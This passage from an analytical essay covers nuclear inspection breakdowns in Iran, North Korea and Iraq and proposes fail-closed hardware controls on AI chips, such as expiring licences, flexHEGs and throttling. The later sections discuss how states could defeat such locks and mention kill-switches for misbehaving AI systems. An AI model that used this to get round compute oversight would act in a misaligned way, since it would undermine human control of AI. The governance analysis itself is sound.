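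Iran's present conduct fits all three motives. The country has been bombed in two wars, and it told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, according to The Times of Israel. It has also used access to bargain, warning that it would retaliate if the Board referred it to the Security Council, and Grossi noted in November that it had not ruled out all cooperation. Neither fear nor bargaining rules out a weapons programme, since fear of attack gives a government an extra reason to want a bomb, and a government that begins by bargaining can change its mind after inspectors have left.

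Inspectors would normally help tell these cases apart. If Iran had begun turning its 60% enriched uranium into weapon-grade material in a declared plant in May 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed within days. If it did so now in a tunnel at Isfahan, the traffic at the entrance might look no different.

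## What other states can do once monitoring has stopped

In January 1961 governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. In *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) argued that this left out half the problem, because a government tempted to cheat also considers how others will react once they find out. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even a high chance of detection will not deter it.

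Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé found a weakness in each possible reaction. World opinion is weak because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may not want to risk its larger policies by imposing them. International organisations can help sustain the will to punish, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses.

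Iklé doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them. "Restorative" measures return the military balance to where it would have been without the treaty. They are a poor deterrent, because a violator gains if it gets away with cheating and loses nothing if it doesn't. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before. But they require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice", and the violator may doubt that anyone will make it.

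Iklé's RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), had already made the central claim that detection deters only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. As a simple formula, cheating does not pay if

r × L > (1 − r) × G

where r is the chance that others punish the violator, L is what it then loses, and G is what it gains if they don't. Detection matters because nobody can punish a violation they haven't noticed. When a state openly expels inspectors, everyone notices at once, so r depends only on whether other governments are willing and able to act. If the state puts that chance at one in ten, the punishment has to cost it more than nine times what it hopes to gain. If the response is purely restorative, L is zero and the condition fails even when the response is certain.

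Iklé was writing about a ban among a few nuclear powers that directly threatened one another. Roberts points out that most parties to a worldwide treaty are not threatened by any particular violator. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. Roberts also describes how allies came to distrust American evidence of violations, which gave them a reason or an excuse not to act. An open expulsion at least removes that excuse, since nobody disputes that the inspectors have gone.

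### How long the Security Council took

North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December 2002. The IAEA's Board deplored its actions "in the strongest terms" on 6 January 2003 and reported the country to the Security Council on 12 February, according to Kerr. That was 47 days after the expulsion order. The Council imposed its first sanctions on 14 October 2006, nearly four years after the order and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

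Those sanctions, in Resolution 1718, included an embargo on arms and luxury goods, an asset freeze and a travel ban for people involved in the nuclear programme. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2018), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, calls them "much too mild" and much too late. He mainly blames China, which opposed effective sanctions until 2017. China feared that North Korea might collapse, which would send refugees into China and leave a united Korea, allied with the United States, on its border.

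By the time the Council imposed sanctions, North Korea had tested a bomb and said that it had reprocessed its spent fuel, so the sanctions came too late to keep it from getting the bomb. The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States in the crisis of 1993 and 1994, said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders. But China had said at the time that it would not accept sanctions, so it is hard to tell how much North Korea feared a vote in the Council.

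The Council was slow with Iran too. Inspectors found undeclared nuclear material there in February 2003. That September the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment, but it cannot bind a state. Goldschmidt dates the first binding Council resolution to December 2006. In November 2003 Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz and no plant to make the gas that centrifuges need. Goldschmidt argues that by early 2006 nobody could have forced it back to that position.

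The second Iranian case began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to The Straits Times, the finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. Israel attacked the next day, and inspections stopped.

UN sanctions returned in September 2025, about three months later, without a new decision to impose them. The resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended the old sanctions and provided for a "snapback". If a party to the deal complained that Iran was not keeping it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made the complaint. The draft to continue the suspension needed nine votes in favour and received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations'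 *Security Council Holds 10001st Meeting on Non-proliferation*. Even with nine votes, a single veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States would have defeated it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning.

The Board's referral of Iran on 9 September 2026 has no such mechanism. New sanctions need a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China can veto. The two countries said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility", quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

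| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors lose access | 27 to 31 December 2002 | 13 June 2025, at the bombed sites |
| Board reports the case to the Council | 12 February 2003 | 9 September 2026 |
| UN sanctions | 14 October 2006, after a nuclear test | September 2025, through the snapback |
| Time from lost access to sanctions | 45 months | About 3 months |
| Inspectors return | July 2007, in exchange for fuel oil | Not to the bombed sites by the end of November 2026 |

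The Western governments had a reason to refer Iran even though vetoes were likely. The American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking for the four that proposed the resolution, said it was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". If the Board had let the matter rest, the next state to shut out inspectors could have cited Iran as a precedent. But the referral added little to the pressure on Iran, which by then already faced the restored sanctions and, as Vaez noted, a naval blockade.

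The snapback solved the problem of delay, but it didn't bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September 2026 that his country was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. North Korea let inspectors in as part of a deal in 2007, after sanctions had begun. Sanctions may have made that deal more attractive, but it also included fuel oil, so it is unclear what sanctions would have achieved alone.

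### Whether force restores verification or ends it

Supporters of military action can argue that inspections are meant to keep a state from building a nuclear weapon, and that bombing can also prevent this. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. Roberts, writing in 2001 about Iraq and North Korea, thought that American action after the Security Council had failed might be acceptable given the alternatives. He argued that it would reassure allies that somebody enforced the rules and help deter other states from acquiring such weapons. If a violation also posed an imminent threat, he thought, holding back could lead to many deaths.

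He also expected such action to anger Russia, China and American allies, which would make the next coalition harder to build. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the Bush administration's reliance on pre-emptive force undercut strengthened inspections, which could settle disputes without war.

In Iran, force ended verification that was still working. Inspectors were visiting the enrichment plants almost daily until the attacks of June 2025 and have not returned. Iran shares responsibility because it kept them out between the two wars, but its refusal rests largely on the danger the attacks created.

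The declared aim of an attack also affects whether inspectors can return. A threat persuades a government to admit inspectors only if it believes that admitting them will stop the attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that President Trump framed regime change as a goal of the 2026 operation, and that the strikes began during negotiations. A government that expects others to try to overthrow it regardless has little to gain from admitting inspectors, whose reports might help the attacker.

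Defenders of the strikes can answer that the damage to the plants was worth the loss of access. Whether they are right depends on how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived, and outsiders cannot verify either because inspections have stopped.

### Iraq: inspection under compulsion

Between 1991 and 2003, the UN Security Council tried to impose inspections on Iraq, which did not want them. *S/RES/687 (1991)* set the terms for ending the Gulf War. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind states and authorise force. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would carry out on-site inspections, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

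UNSCOM had powers that the IAEA lacks under an ordinary safeguards agreement. The UN Security Council authorised it to designate additional sites itself, whereas an IAEA special inspection needs the state's agreement. A second resolution that October required Iraq to "accept unconditionally the inspectors" whom UNSCOM chose, so Iraq had no right to object to individual inspectors. The arrangement also had no withdrawal clause.

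Even the inspections in Iraq began with a form of consent. Iraq's National Assembly accepted Resolution 687 on 6 April 1991, and the formal ceasefire took effect on that basis, as a letter in UN records confirms. Iraq accepted because it had just lost a war. It called the plans for long-term monitoring unlawful and did not accept them until November 1993, two years after the Security Council approved them.

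The table lists the main confrontations, mostly from the chronology published as the United Nations' *UNSCOM*.

| Date | What Iraq refused or threatened | Pressure on Iraq | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Entry to the Agriculture Ministry, where UNSCOM expected to find weapons archives | Council members threaten enforcement | Entry after about three weeks |
| January 1993 | UNSCOM's use of its own aircraft | Air raids by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Flights resume |
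| June and July 1993 | Cameras at two test stands for missile engines | The Council warns of "serious consequences" | Iraq accepts the cameras |
| October 1994 | Threat to stop cooperating, with troops moving towards Kuwait | American deployment and a Council resolution | Iraq pulls back and resumes cooperation |
| November 1997 | American inspectors | Travel restrictions on Iraqi officials; Russian mediation | UNSCOM returns with its full staff after eight days |
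| December 1997 to February 1998 | Eight "presidential sites" | Threat of American strikes; mediation by Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general | Entry under special procedures |
| October 1998 | All of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring | Four days of American and British air strikes | No inspectors for almost four years |

The pressure produced results. In March 1992 Iraq declared 89 ballistic missiles that it had previously hidden. By June 1994 UNSCOM had destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons material and the equipment for making it. In July 1995, after the inspectors had assembled what the United Nations calls "irrefutable evidence", Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme, having admitted only to a "defensive" one three years earlier.

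Iraqi officials controlled access to the sites and could use any delay to remove or destroy material or documents. When inspectors finally entered the Agriculture Ministry, the evidence suggested that someone had removed material while they waited. In September 1997, inspectors outside another site watched and filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping cans of ash into a river, according to the United Nations. The inspectors had a legal right to immediate entry but no means of forcing it. Security Council demands did not always get them in either. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate access to all sites, and the next day Iraq turned away another team, the United Nations records.

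UNSCOM could install cameras at the test stands only after Iraq agreed, and could keep using them only while Iraq cooperated. On 31 October 1998, after seven years of compulsory inspection, Iraq announced that it was halting all of UNSCOM's activities, including the monitoring. Four days later, according to the United Nations, UNSCOM's chairman told the Security Council that he could not give it "any level of assurance" that Iraq was meeting its obligations. North Korea also ended monitoring by announcement in 2002.

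Compulsion changed the consequences of refusing. For a time they were severe enough that Iraq usually gave way within days or weeks. As early as 1997, the Washington Institute observed that the Council had met Iraqi challenges with "diminishing vigor" since the war. Roberts reports that some permanent members wanted to trade in Iraqi oil again and that states were gradually breaking the sanctions.

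The reward for complying had also become doubtful. The Council reviewed its sanctions periodically, and several times it responded to obstruction by suspending the reviews, which postponed any relief. This gives a government a reason to cooperate only if it expects cooperation to bring relief. American leaders hinted that the sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if UNSCOM found Iraq free of banned weapons. If Iraq expected to suffer the sanctions whether or not it complied, refusing inspectors added nothing to L in the formula.

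Iraq also claimed that the inspectors were spies. In January 1998 it blocked a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, and accused him of spying, which the Americans denied, according to Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). A year later the United States admitted that UN inspectors had installed equipment used to spy on Saddam Hussein, according to KTVZ's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. The admission gives later host states, including Iran, a documented reason to worry about what inspectors might pass on, though it doesn't prove the charge against Ritter or excuse Iraq's concealment of weapons.

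UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors shortly before the air strikes of December 1998 and never returned to Iraq, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A year later the UN Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, but Roberts noted in 2001 that it had yet to send a single inspector into the country. After the air raids of January 1993, while UNSCOM was still working, Iraq restored its specific right to use aircraft. The 1998 strikes followed a complete refusal, and Iraq gave no access in response.

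Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Iraq agreed to their return on 16 September, and on 8 November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which demanded immediate and unimpeded access. The threat gave inspectors access to sites that had stayed closed for almost four years despite sanctions and air strikes. But keeping an army ready to invade is expensive, and the inspectors had less than four months before American forces invaded on 20 March 2003. The United States maintained that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, but its forces later found no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Other governments may conclude from this that admitting inspectors does not prevent an invasion.

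### Measures agreed in advance

The Council was slow because it had to agree on each case after the violation, when its permanent members already had interests to protect. In January 2006, Goldschmidt first proposed that the Council agree on its response in advance, without knowing which state would violate the rules. *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2006) called for a "generic and binding resolution" that would apply to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance.

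His 2018 version works in stages:

1. The IAEA finds a state in non-compliance and asks the Council to act.
2. The Council automatically adopts a resolution on that state. It gives inspectors wider access for a limited time, including to people, documents and military sites.
3. The state must also suspend its nuclear fuel-cycle work. For each facility it must sign a safeguards agreement that stays in force if the state leaves the NPT.
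4. If the agency's director general cannot report within 60 days that the state is complying, the Council meets immediately to consider sanctions.

The level of sanctions would not be fixed in advance, and the permanent members could still veto them. Goldschmidt expects the deadline to make early sanctions more likely, because a member that wanted to protect the violator would have to do so openly and soon.

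He proposes a second resolution for states that give notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It would declare any such notice a threat to international peace and require the Council to meet at once. Each permanent member would also state that it did not intend to cast the only veto against sanctions on the withdrawing state. The statement would not be legally binding.

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wanted a much harsher timetable: a demand that the violator reverse course, then an end to all international trade with it in the third week, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth. Christopher Ford, another former State Department official, who had attended the Board's meetings on Iran from 2003, considers both schemes in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009). He thinks the Council probably has the legal power to create such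 a mechanism but doubts that its permanent members would agree to one. Normally any one of the five can block a measure, but under an automatic rule all five would have to agree to stop it. Ford sees no reason for Russia and China to give up the power to protect a particular state.

The snapback is the best evidence against this objection, but it shows only that permanent members will bind themselves in a narrow case. Russia and China accepted it in 2015, and ten years later it restored sanctions that neither could block. They had accepted it for a limited period and for one country, which had itself agreed to the deal. A permanent rule for all states could one day apply to an ally they haven't yet thought of.

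Ford also worries that if a Board finding set off automatic penalties, governments would fight over the finding rather than over the penalties. There are signs of this already, even though a finding leads only to a report to the Council. In February 1993 the Board kept the word "non-compliance" out of a resolution on North Korea because using it would have obliged the Board to report the case. The Board took more than three years to report Iran after the discoveries of 2002. Heavier consequences would give its members more reason to delay, so the delay would move from the Council to the Board. Ford therefore favours Goldschmidt's more modest measures, such as wider inspection rights, over automatic punishment.

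In Iran's recent case, if the Council had adopted its resolution on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, the 60 days would have ended on 11 August, 13 months before the Board actually referred the case. The Council would then have had to debate sanctions, but Russia or China could still have vetoed them. A pledge against lone vetoes, even if it covered non-compliance as well as withdrawal, would not have applied if both had objected. The pledge might have mattered more for North Korea in 2003, if China had been the only permanent member opposed. The wider inspection rights would have helped the agency little in Iran, which was already refusing to let inspectors use the rights they had.

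## Controls that stop the machine when they are removed

Fifteen years before Iklé asked what should follow detection, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) concluded that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the senior State Department official who chaired the American committee that produced it, and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's panel of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was on the panel.

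The consultants objected to inspection mainly because the work leading to a power plant and the work leading to a bomb are the same for much of the way. Inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its government intended, and governments can change their minds. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would make a career of policing other people's plants.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would control the world's uranium. It would own and run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, while governments could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. The authority would spread its plants across countries so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its own soil.

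A government that wanted a bomb would then have to take a plant away from its international staff, and everyone would understand why. The plan also simplified inspection, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The 1946 plan would have blocked the route that Iran later took. The NPT lets a country own an enrichment plant as long as inspectors can check it, so Iran could reduce monitoring gradually at plants it already owned and argue about the legality of each step. Under the 1946 plan, Iran would have owned no such plant, and taking one over would have been a single, unmistakable act.

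The plan would not have prevented a seizure. International engineers cannot hold off an army, and anyone with trained operators could run a captured plant. Whoever seized it would also get any stored bomb material the same day. Nor does a clearer alarm make governments respond faster. North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors in December 2002 was about as clear as possible, and UN sanctions still took almost four years. The plan was never tried, because the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States proposed to the United Nations in June 1946.

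### What happens when the control is gone

A control is fail-open if the machine it controls keeps running when the control is removed. Inspectors, seals and cameras are all fail-open. A reactor keeps running after someone covers its cameras, as does a plant that has been captured.

A fail-closed control stops the machine if the control is removed or goes silent. On many trains, the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The nearest nuclear equivalent is imported fuel. If the foreign supplier stops deliveries, a power reactor can run only until its present fuel is used up. Once a country has its own centrifuges and uranium, it can enrich without permission from abroad.

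A tamper-evident device, such as a seal, only shows that someone has interfered with it, whereas a tamper-responsive device disables itself. A tamper-responsive device can still be fail-open. For example, a camera might erase its secret key when someone opens it, so that nobody can forge its pictures, but the reactor it was monitoring would keep running.

| Control | If someone removes or silences it | If someone interferes with it |
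|---|---|---|
| Seal on a fuel store | The store can be opened and emptied | It leaves a trace |
| Camera that erases its key when opened | The reactor keeps running | The camera disables itself |
| Expiring licence for a chip | The chip stops when the licence runs out | Depends on how the chip protects the licence check |
| Chip in a tamper-responsive enclosure | The chip stops | The enclosure disables the chip |

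An expiring licence stops a chip only if the chip cannot work without the part that checks the licence. If an owner can remove that part and leave the rest intact, the control is fail-open. Designers therefore try to make the check inseparable from the chip.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

Several researchers have proposed fail-closed controls for AI chips. Developers train their largest AI models on thousands of these chips at once, in big data centres. A treaty that limited such training would need a way to check how countries used their chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so they could build in a control at the factory, before the host state receives the chips.

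The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, outlined an early version of such a control (CNAS, 2024). A security module for all high-performance data centre chips would block any chip that lacked current software or, where required, a current operating licence.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, called flexHEGs. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory.

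Suppose governments agree on a maximum amount of computation for training any one model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind the results its chip produces and sends the results with a signed receipt for that count. Other guarantee processors add up the receipts. The developer can then prove that the model stayed below the limit without revealing how it was built or the exact total.

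Chip owners could use the system only to prove that they had kept the rule. They could still break it, but they could then no longer prove that they had kept it. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could block any operation that would take the model over the limit. To keep the rules current, it could also require a software update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived.

The kind of enclosure a chip needs depends on whether its owner is cheating secretly or openly. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past use, because a secret cheat has to worry about leaving traces. A state that has expelled its inspectors doesn't have that worry, so guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before anyone can get around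 the rules.

Such an enclosure might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical properties. When a sensor detected the change, the enclosure could send a destructive voltage through the chip or trigger thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the main power was off. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

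AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure. Some give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out without leaving a way in. Chips also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Training on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians may not open an enclosure, it needs spare chips inside, or the owner has to throw away working chips along with the broken ones. If the enclosure is designed to disable its chip when it detects tampering, a false alarm would destroy the chip.

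### A licence that runs out

The simplest fail-closed control for a chip is permission that has to be renewed. The chip needs a regular signal to keep working, so blocking the signal stops it. A remote stop command would not be enough because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out such a scheme in detail. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block would perform some simple but necessary task, such as routing data, and would refuse to do it without authorisation. The cycle runs as follows:

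1. **Start.** The chip powers on. Each security block sets its usage allowance to zero and holds back the logic it controls.
2. **Request.** The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
3. **Licence.** If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that random number.
4. **Check.** The owner returns the licence to the chip. The block checks the signature with a public key that is fixed in its circuits.
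5. **Use.** If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and lets its logic work. Each operation uses up one unit.
6. **Expiry.** When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its logic again, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because each new request contains a different number. The public key can verify signatures but not create them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot use it to forge a licence.

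Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie argues that having so many blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find just one weak point. The attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic beside them.

The allowance in Petrie's design counts operations, so it has no expiry date. A state that expected its licences to stop could save its allowance by leaving its chips idle but switched on. A power cut would erase the saved allowance, because it returns to zero at every start. Petrie and Aarne would instead let a flexHEG use a secure clock, which keeps running whether or not the chip is working. They also consider a counter, but note that owners might secretly save up their usage.

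A chip whose licence expires can be slowed or restricted instead of shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of possible controls, describes a RAND proposal under which a chip without a current licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that always allows certain safe or small tasks, which would protect hospitals or weather services that share the hardware. The baseline would have to be strict enough to deny useful computing power to a state that breaks the treaty, but not so strict that it hardly differs from a shutdown. If it contained a security flaw, nobody could force the owner to install a fix.

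Fail-closed controls can also stop machines that should be running. If the authoriser lost all copies of its signing keys, every chip that needed them would eventually stop and stay stopped. Petrie therefore recommends several backups in different places, and splitting control of the keys so that one thief could not issue licences. (Which governments should hold them is a political question that his paper leaves open.)

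Licences can work without a permanent internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips can check them offline and receive renewals by physical delivery. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way data links for secure sites, which would let licences in and nothing out. This wouldn't be enough for Petrie's scheme, because the random numbers have to leave the building before the authoriser can sign anything. These numbers total only about 10 kilobytes, but the operators of a military data centre might object to sending out even that.

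### What exists so far

Petrie's off-switch is a design, and his paper reports no working chip. Parts of it resemble products that companies already sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the RAND proposal with Intel On Demand, a commercial system that unlocks processor features.

FlexHEGs are somewhat further along. By April 2025 a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail, which helps to show what kind of work the chip is doing. Nvidia also offered an early form of "confidential computing", which can provide evidence of what software a machine ran, though Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A complete flexHEG would also need a trusted guarantee processor and software able to recognise forbidden work.

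Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for small security devices for decades. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the top rating under the relevant American standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The devices these enclosures protect are much smaller and run much cooler than an AI chip. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product stops attempts to disable controls on a chip, but this is the company's own claim. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among "proposed solutions".

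The most detailed new results of 2026 come from *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), which simulated an Nvidia A100 chip running AI models and restricted its memory system to slow it down. Reducing one kind of on-chip memory to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but barely affected how fast the chip generated the answer. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond slowed answer generation by 80% and hardly changed prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

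The simulation suggests that throttling would be quick and need only tiny extra circuits. It doesn't show whether a state could remove them, because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip. They also tested finished models answering prompts, whereas a treaty might focus more on training new ones.

Their throttle is not necessarily fail-closed either. One way to trigger it is a signed message from a trusted authority, and they acknowledge that an opponent may try to block that message, which would leave the chip at full speed. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a switch that likewise acts when it receives a trigger from an outside monitor. This may work well against a misbehaving AI system in a data centre whose owner wants it stopped, but a host state that wanted to keep its chips running could cut the connection.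 Combining the throttle with an expiring licence would solve that problem, because the chip would slow down unless the licence was renewed.

### A stopped licence in numbers

In an invented example, a host state has 100,000 AI chips on 30-day licences, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. On the day it breaks the treaty, the authoriser stops all renewals. The average chip has 15 days left, so the state retains

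100,000 chips × 15 days = 1.5 million chip-days

About 3,300 of the 100,000 chips stop each day as their licences expire, and after 30 days all of them have stopped. If cameras had been the only control, all 100,000 would still be running.

The remaining 1.5 million chip-days would more than cover the 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,000 chips, which used 864,000 chip-days. If the state could spread such a job over every chip that still had a licence, it could in principle finish the job in 10 or 11 days. Shorter licences leave fewer chip-days to use, but they make ordinary operation more fragile, as the next table shows for the same 100,000 chips.

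| Licence length | Chip-days left when renewals stop | Chips that would stop if the authoriser were offline for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 days | 1.5 million | About 3,300 |
| 90 days | 4.5 million | About 1,100 |

These figures assume that the state has not planned the break. A government planning its exit would renew as many licences as it could beforehand. If every chip got a fresh 30-day licence on the last day, the remainder would double to 3 million chip-days. The authoriser can limit this by refusing early renewals, and a sudden rush of requests would be a warning.

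If the state could also free 200 chips a day from the licence check, starting with those that had already stopped, it would need 500 days to free all 100,000. On day 30 it would have 6,000 working chips, or 6% of its original number. The freed chips would take until about day 122 to do as much work in total as the expiring licences had allowed.

That is a long warning time compared with the weeks Iran might need for its enriched uranium, but governments would still have to act within it. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and took 454 days to refer it to the Security Council, on 9 September 2026. In that time, the state in the example would free 90,800 chips.

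The steady rate of 200 a day is the example's weakest assumption. A state might free no chips for 180 days while its engineers looked for a method, then free 2,000 a day and finish on day 230, in less than half the time the steady rate would take. If the engineers found a flaw in software or logic that all the chips shared, the state might free the whole stock almost at once.

### What could defeat the lock

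Petrie and Aarne write that a state openly breaking its commitments could put thousands of technical experts to work on finding flaws, and then exploit a flaw across all its chips. A state that holds the chips could also attack them physically. Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate the cost per chip, but they think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

Petrie designed his off-switch mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and he treats a state acting openly as the "ambitious" case. He would put several kinds of security block on each chip, using different forms of cryptography or none, so that an attacker would need a separate method to defeat each kind.

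Petrie and Aarne note that getting round a licence requirement might require altering thousands or millions of chips, while stealing a valuable AI model might require breaking into only one. A fail-closed control is therefore better suited to limiting large training projects than to keeping a finished model from escaping. They consider the protection secure enough if breaking it would not be worthwhile for most states, but do not claim it would be perfect.

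A state might also build in a weakness before the treaty begins, especially if it helps to design or manufacture the controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend testing a random sample of finished devices in great detail. If testers examine a share s of all devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad device is

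1 − (1 − s)^n

If one device in every thousand is tested, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance is over 99.9% if 10,000 devices are compromised, but only about 10% if 100 are. Even if a compromised device is sampled, the test has to recognise the fault, which is hard if someone has hidden it in the approved design.

Chips that never had a lock are a more immediate difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add integrated controls to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launched, a range based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer seriously starts work. If work started in January 2027, the replacement would end between autumn 2030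 and late 2034.

The first part of the estimate is rough, because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second part depends on rapid growth. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If all new chips had locks and nobody scrapped an old one, the unprotected share of computing power after t years would be 1/2.3^t, or about 8% after three years. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, the share after three years would be about 30%. In either case, the old chips would still exist, and would matter less only because newer projects needed far more computing power than the old chips could supply.

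Some options are faster. Petrie has proposed changing the built-in software of existing chips so that they require a licence, although he considers this approach more vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne think a separate device added to existing equipment could be ready in two to four years if it were easy to integrate. They propose starting development with a tamper-evident enclosure, which suits a state that still admits inspectors.

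*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk, describes a system that doesn't need chips that both sides trust. It relies on guards, physical inspection and devices that record network traffic. This removes the wait for new chips, but enforcement again depends on the host state's consent, because its data centres keep running if it sends the guards away.

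FlexHEGs need some of the same cooperation. Aarne and Petrie want an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips without locks. They would also install cameras and station staff from each major bloc at participating factories. A state with its own chip industry could remove the cameras and expel the staff, as North Korea did at Yongbyon. Its locked chips would stay locked, but Petrie and colleagues concede that the state could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without locks.

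## Would an AI enforcer be harder to switch off?

A locked chip stops unless somebody renews its licence, so somebody has to judge whether the host state is still keeping the treaty. If a board of governments has that job, the chips may keep running for as long as the IAEA's Board argued over Iran. The job could instead go to an AI enforcer, an AI system that judges compliance with a treaty and triggers consequences without a new decision by governments. No government is known to have built one.

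Software that only analyses monitoring data isn't an enforcer. A program might search thousands of satellite images of Yongbyon and flag a new cooling unit, but an IAEA analyst would still have to check the alert, and the Board would still have to vote. Better analysis shortens the time it takes to detect a violation, but not the time it takes to decide what to do about it.

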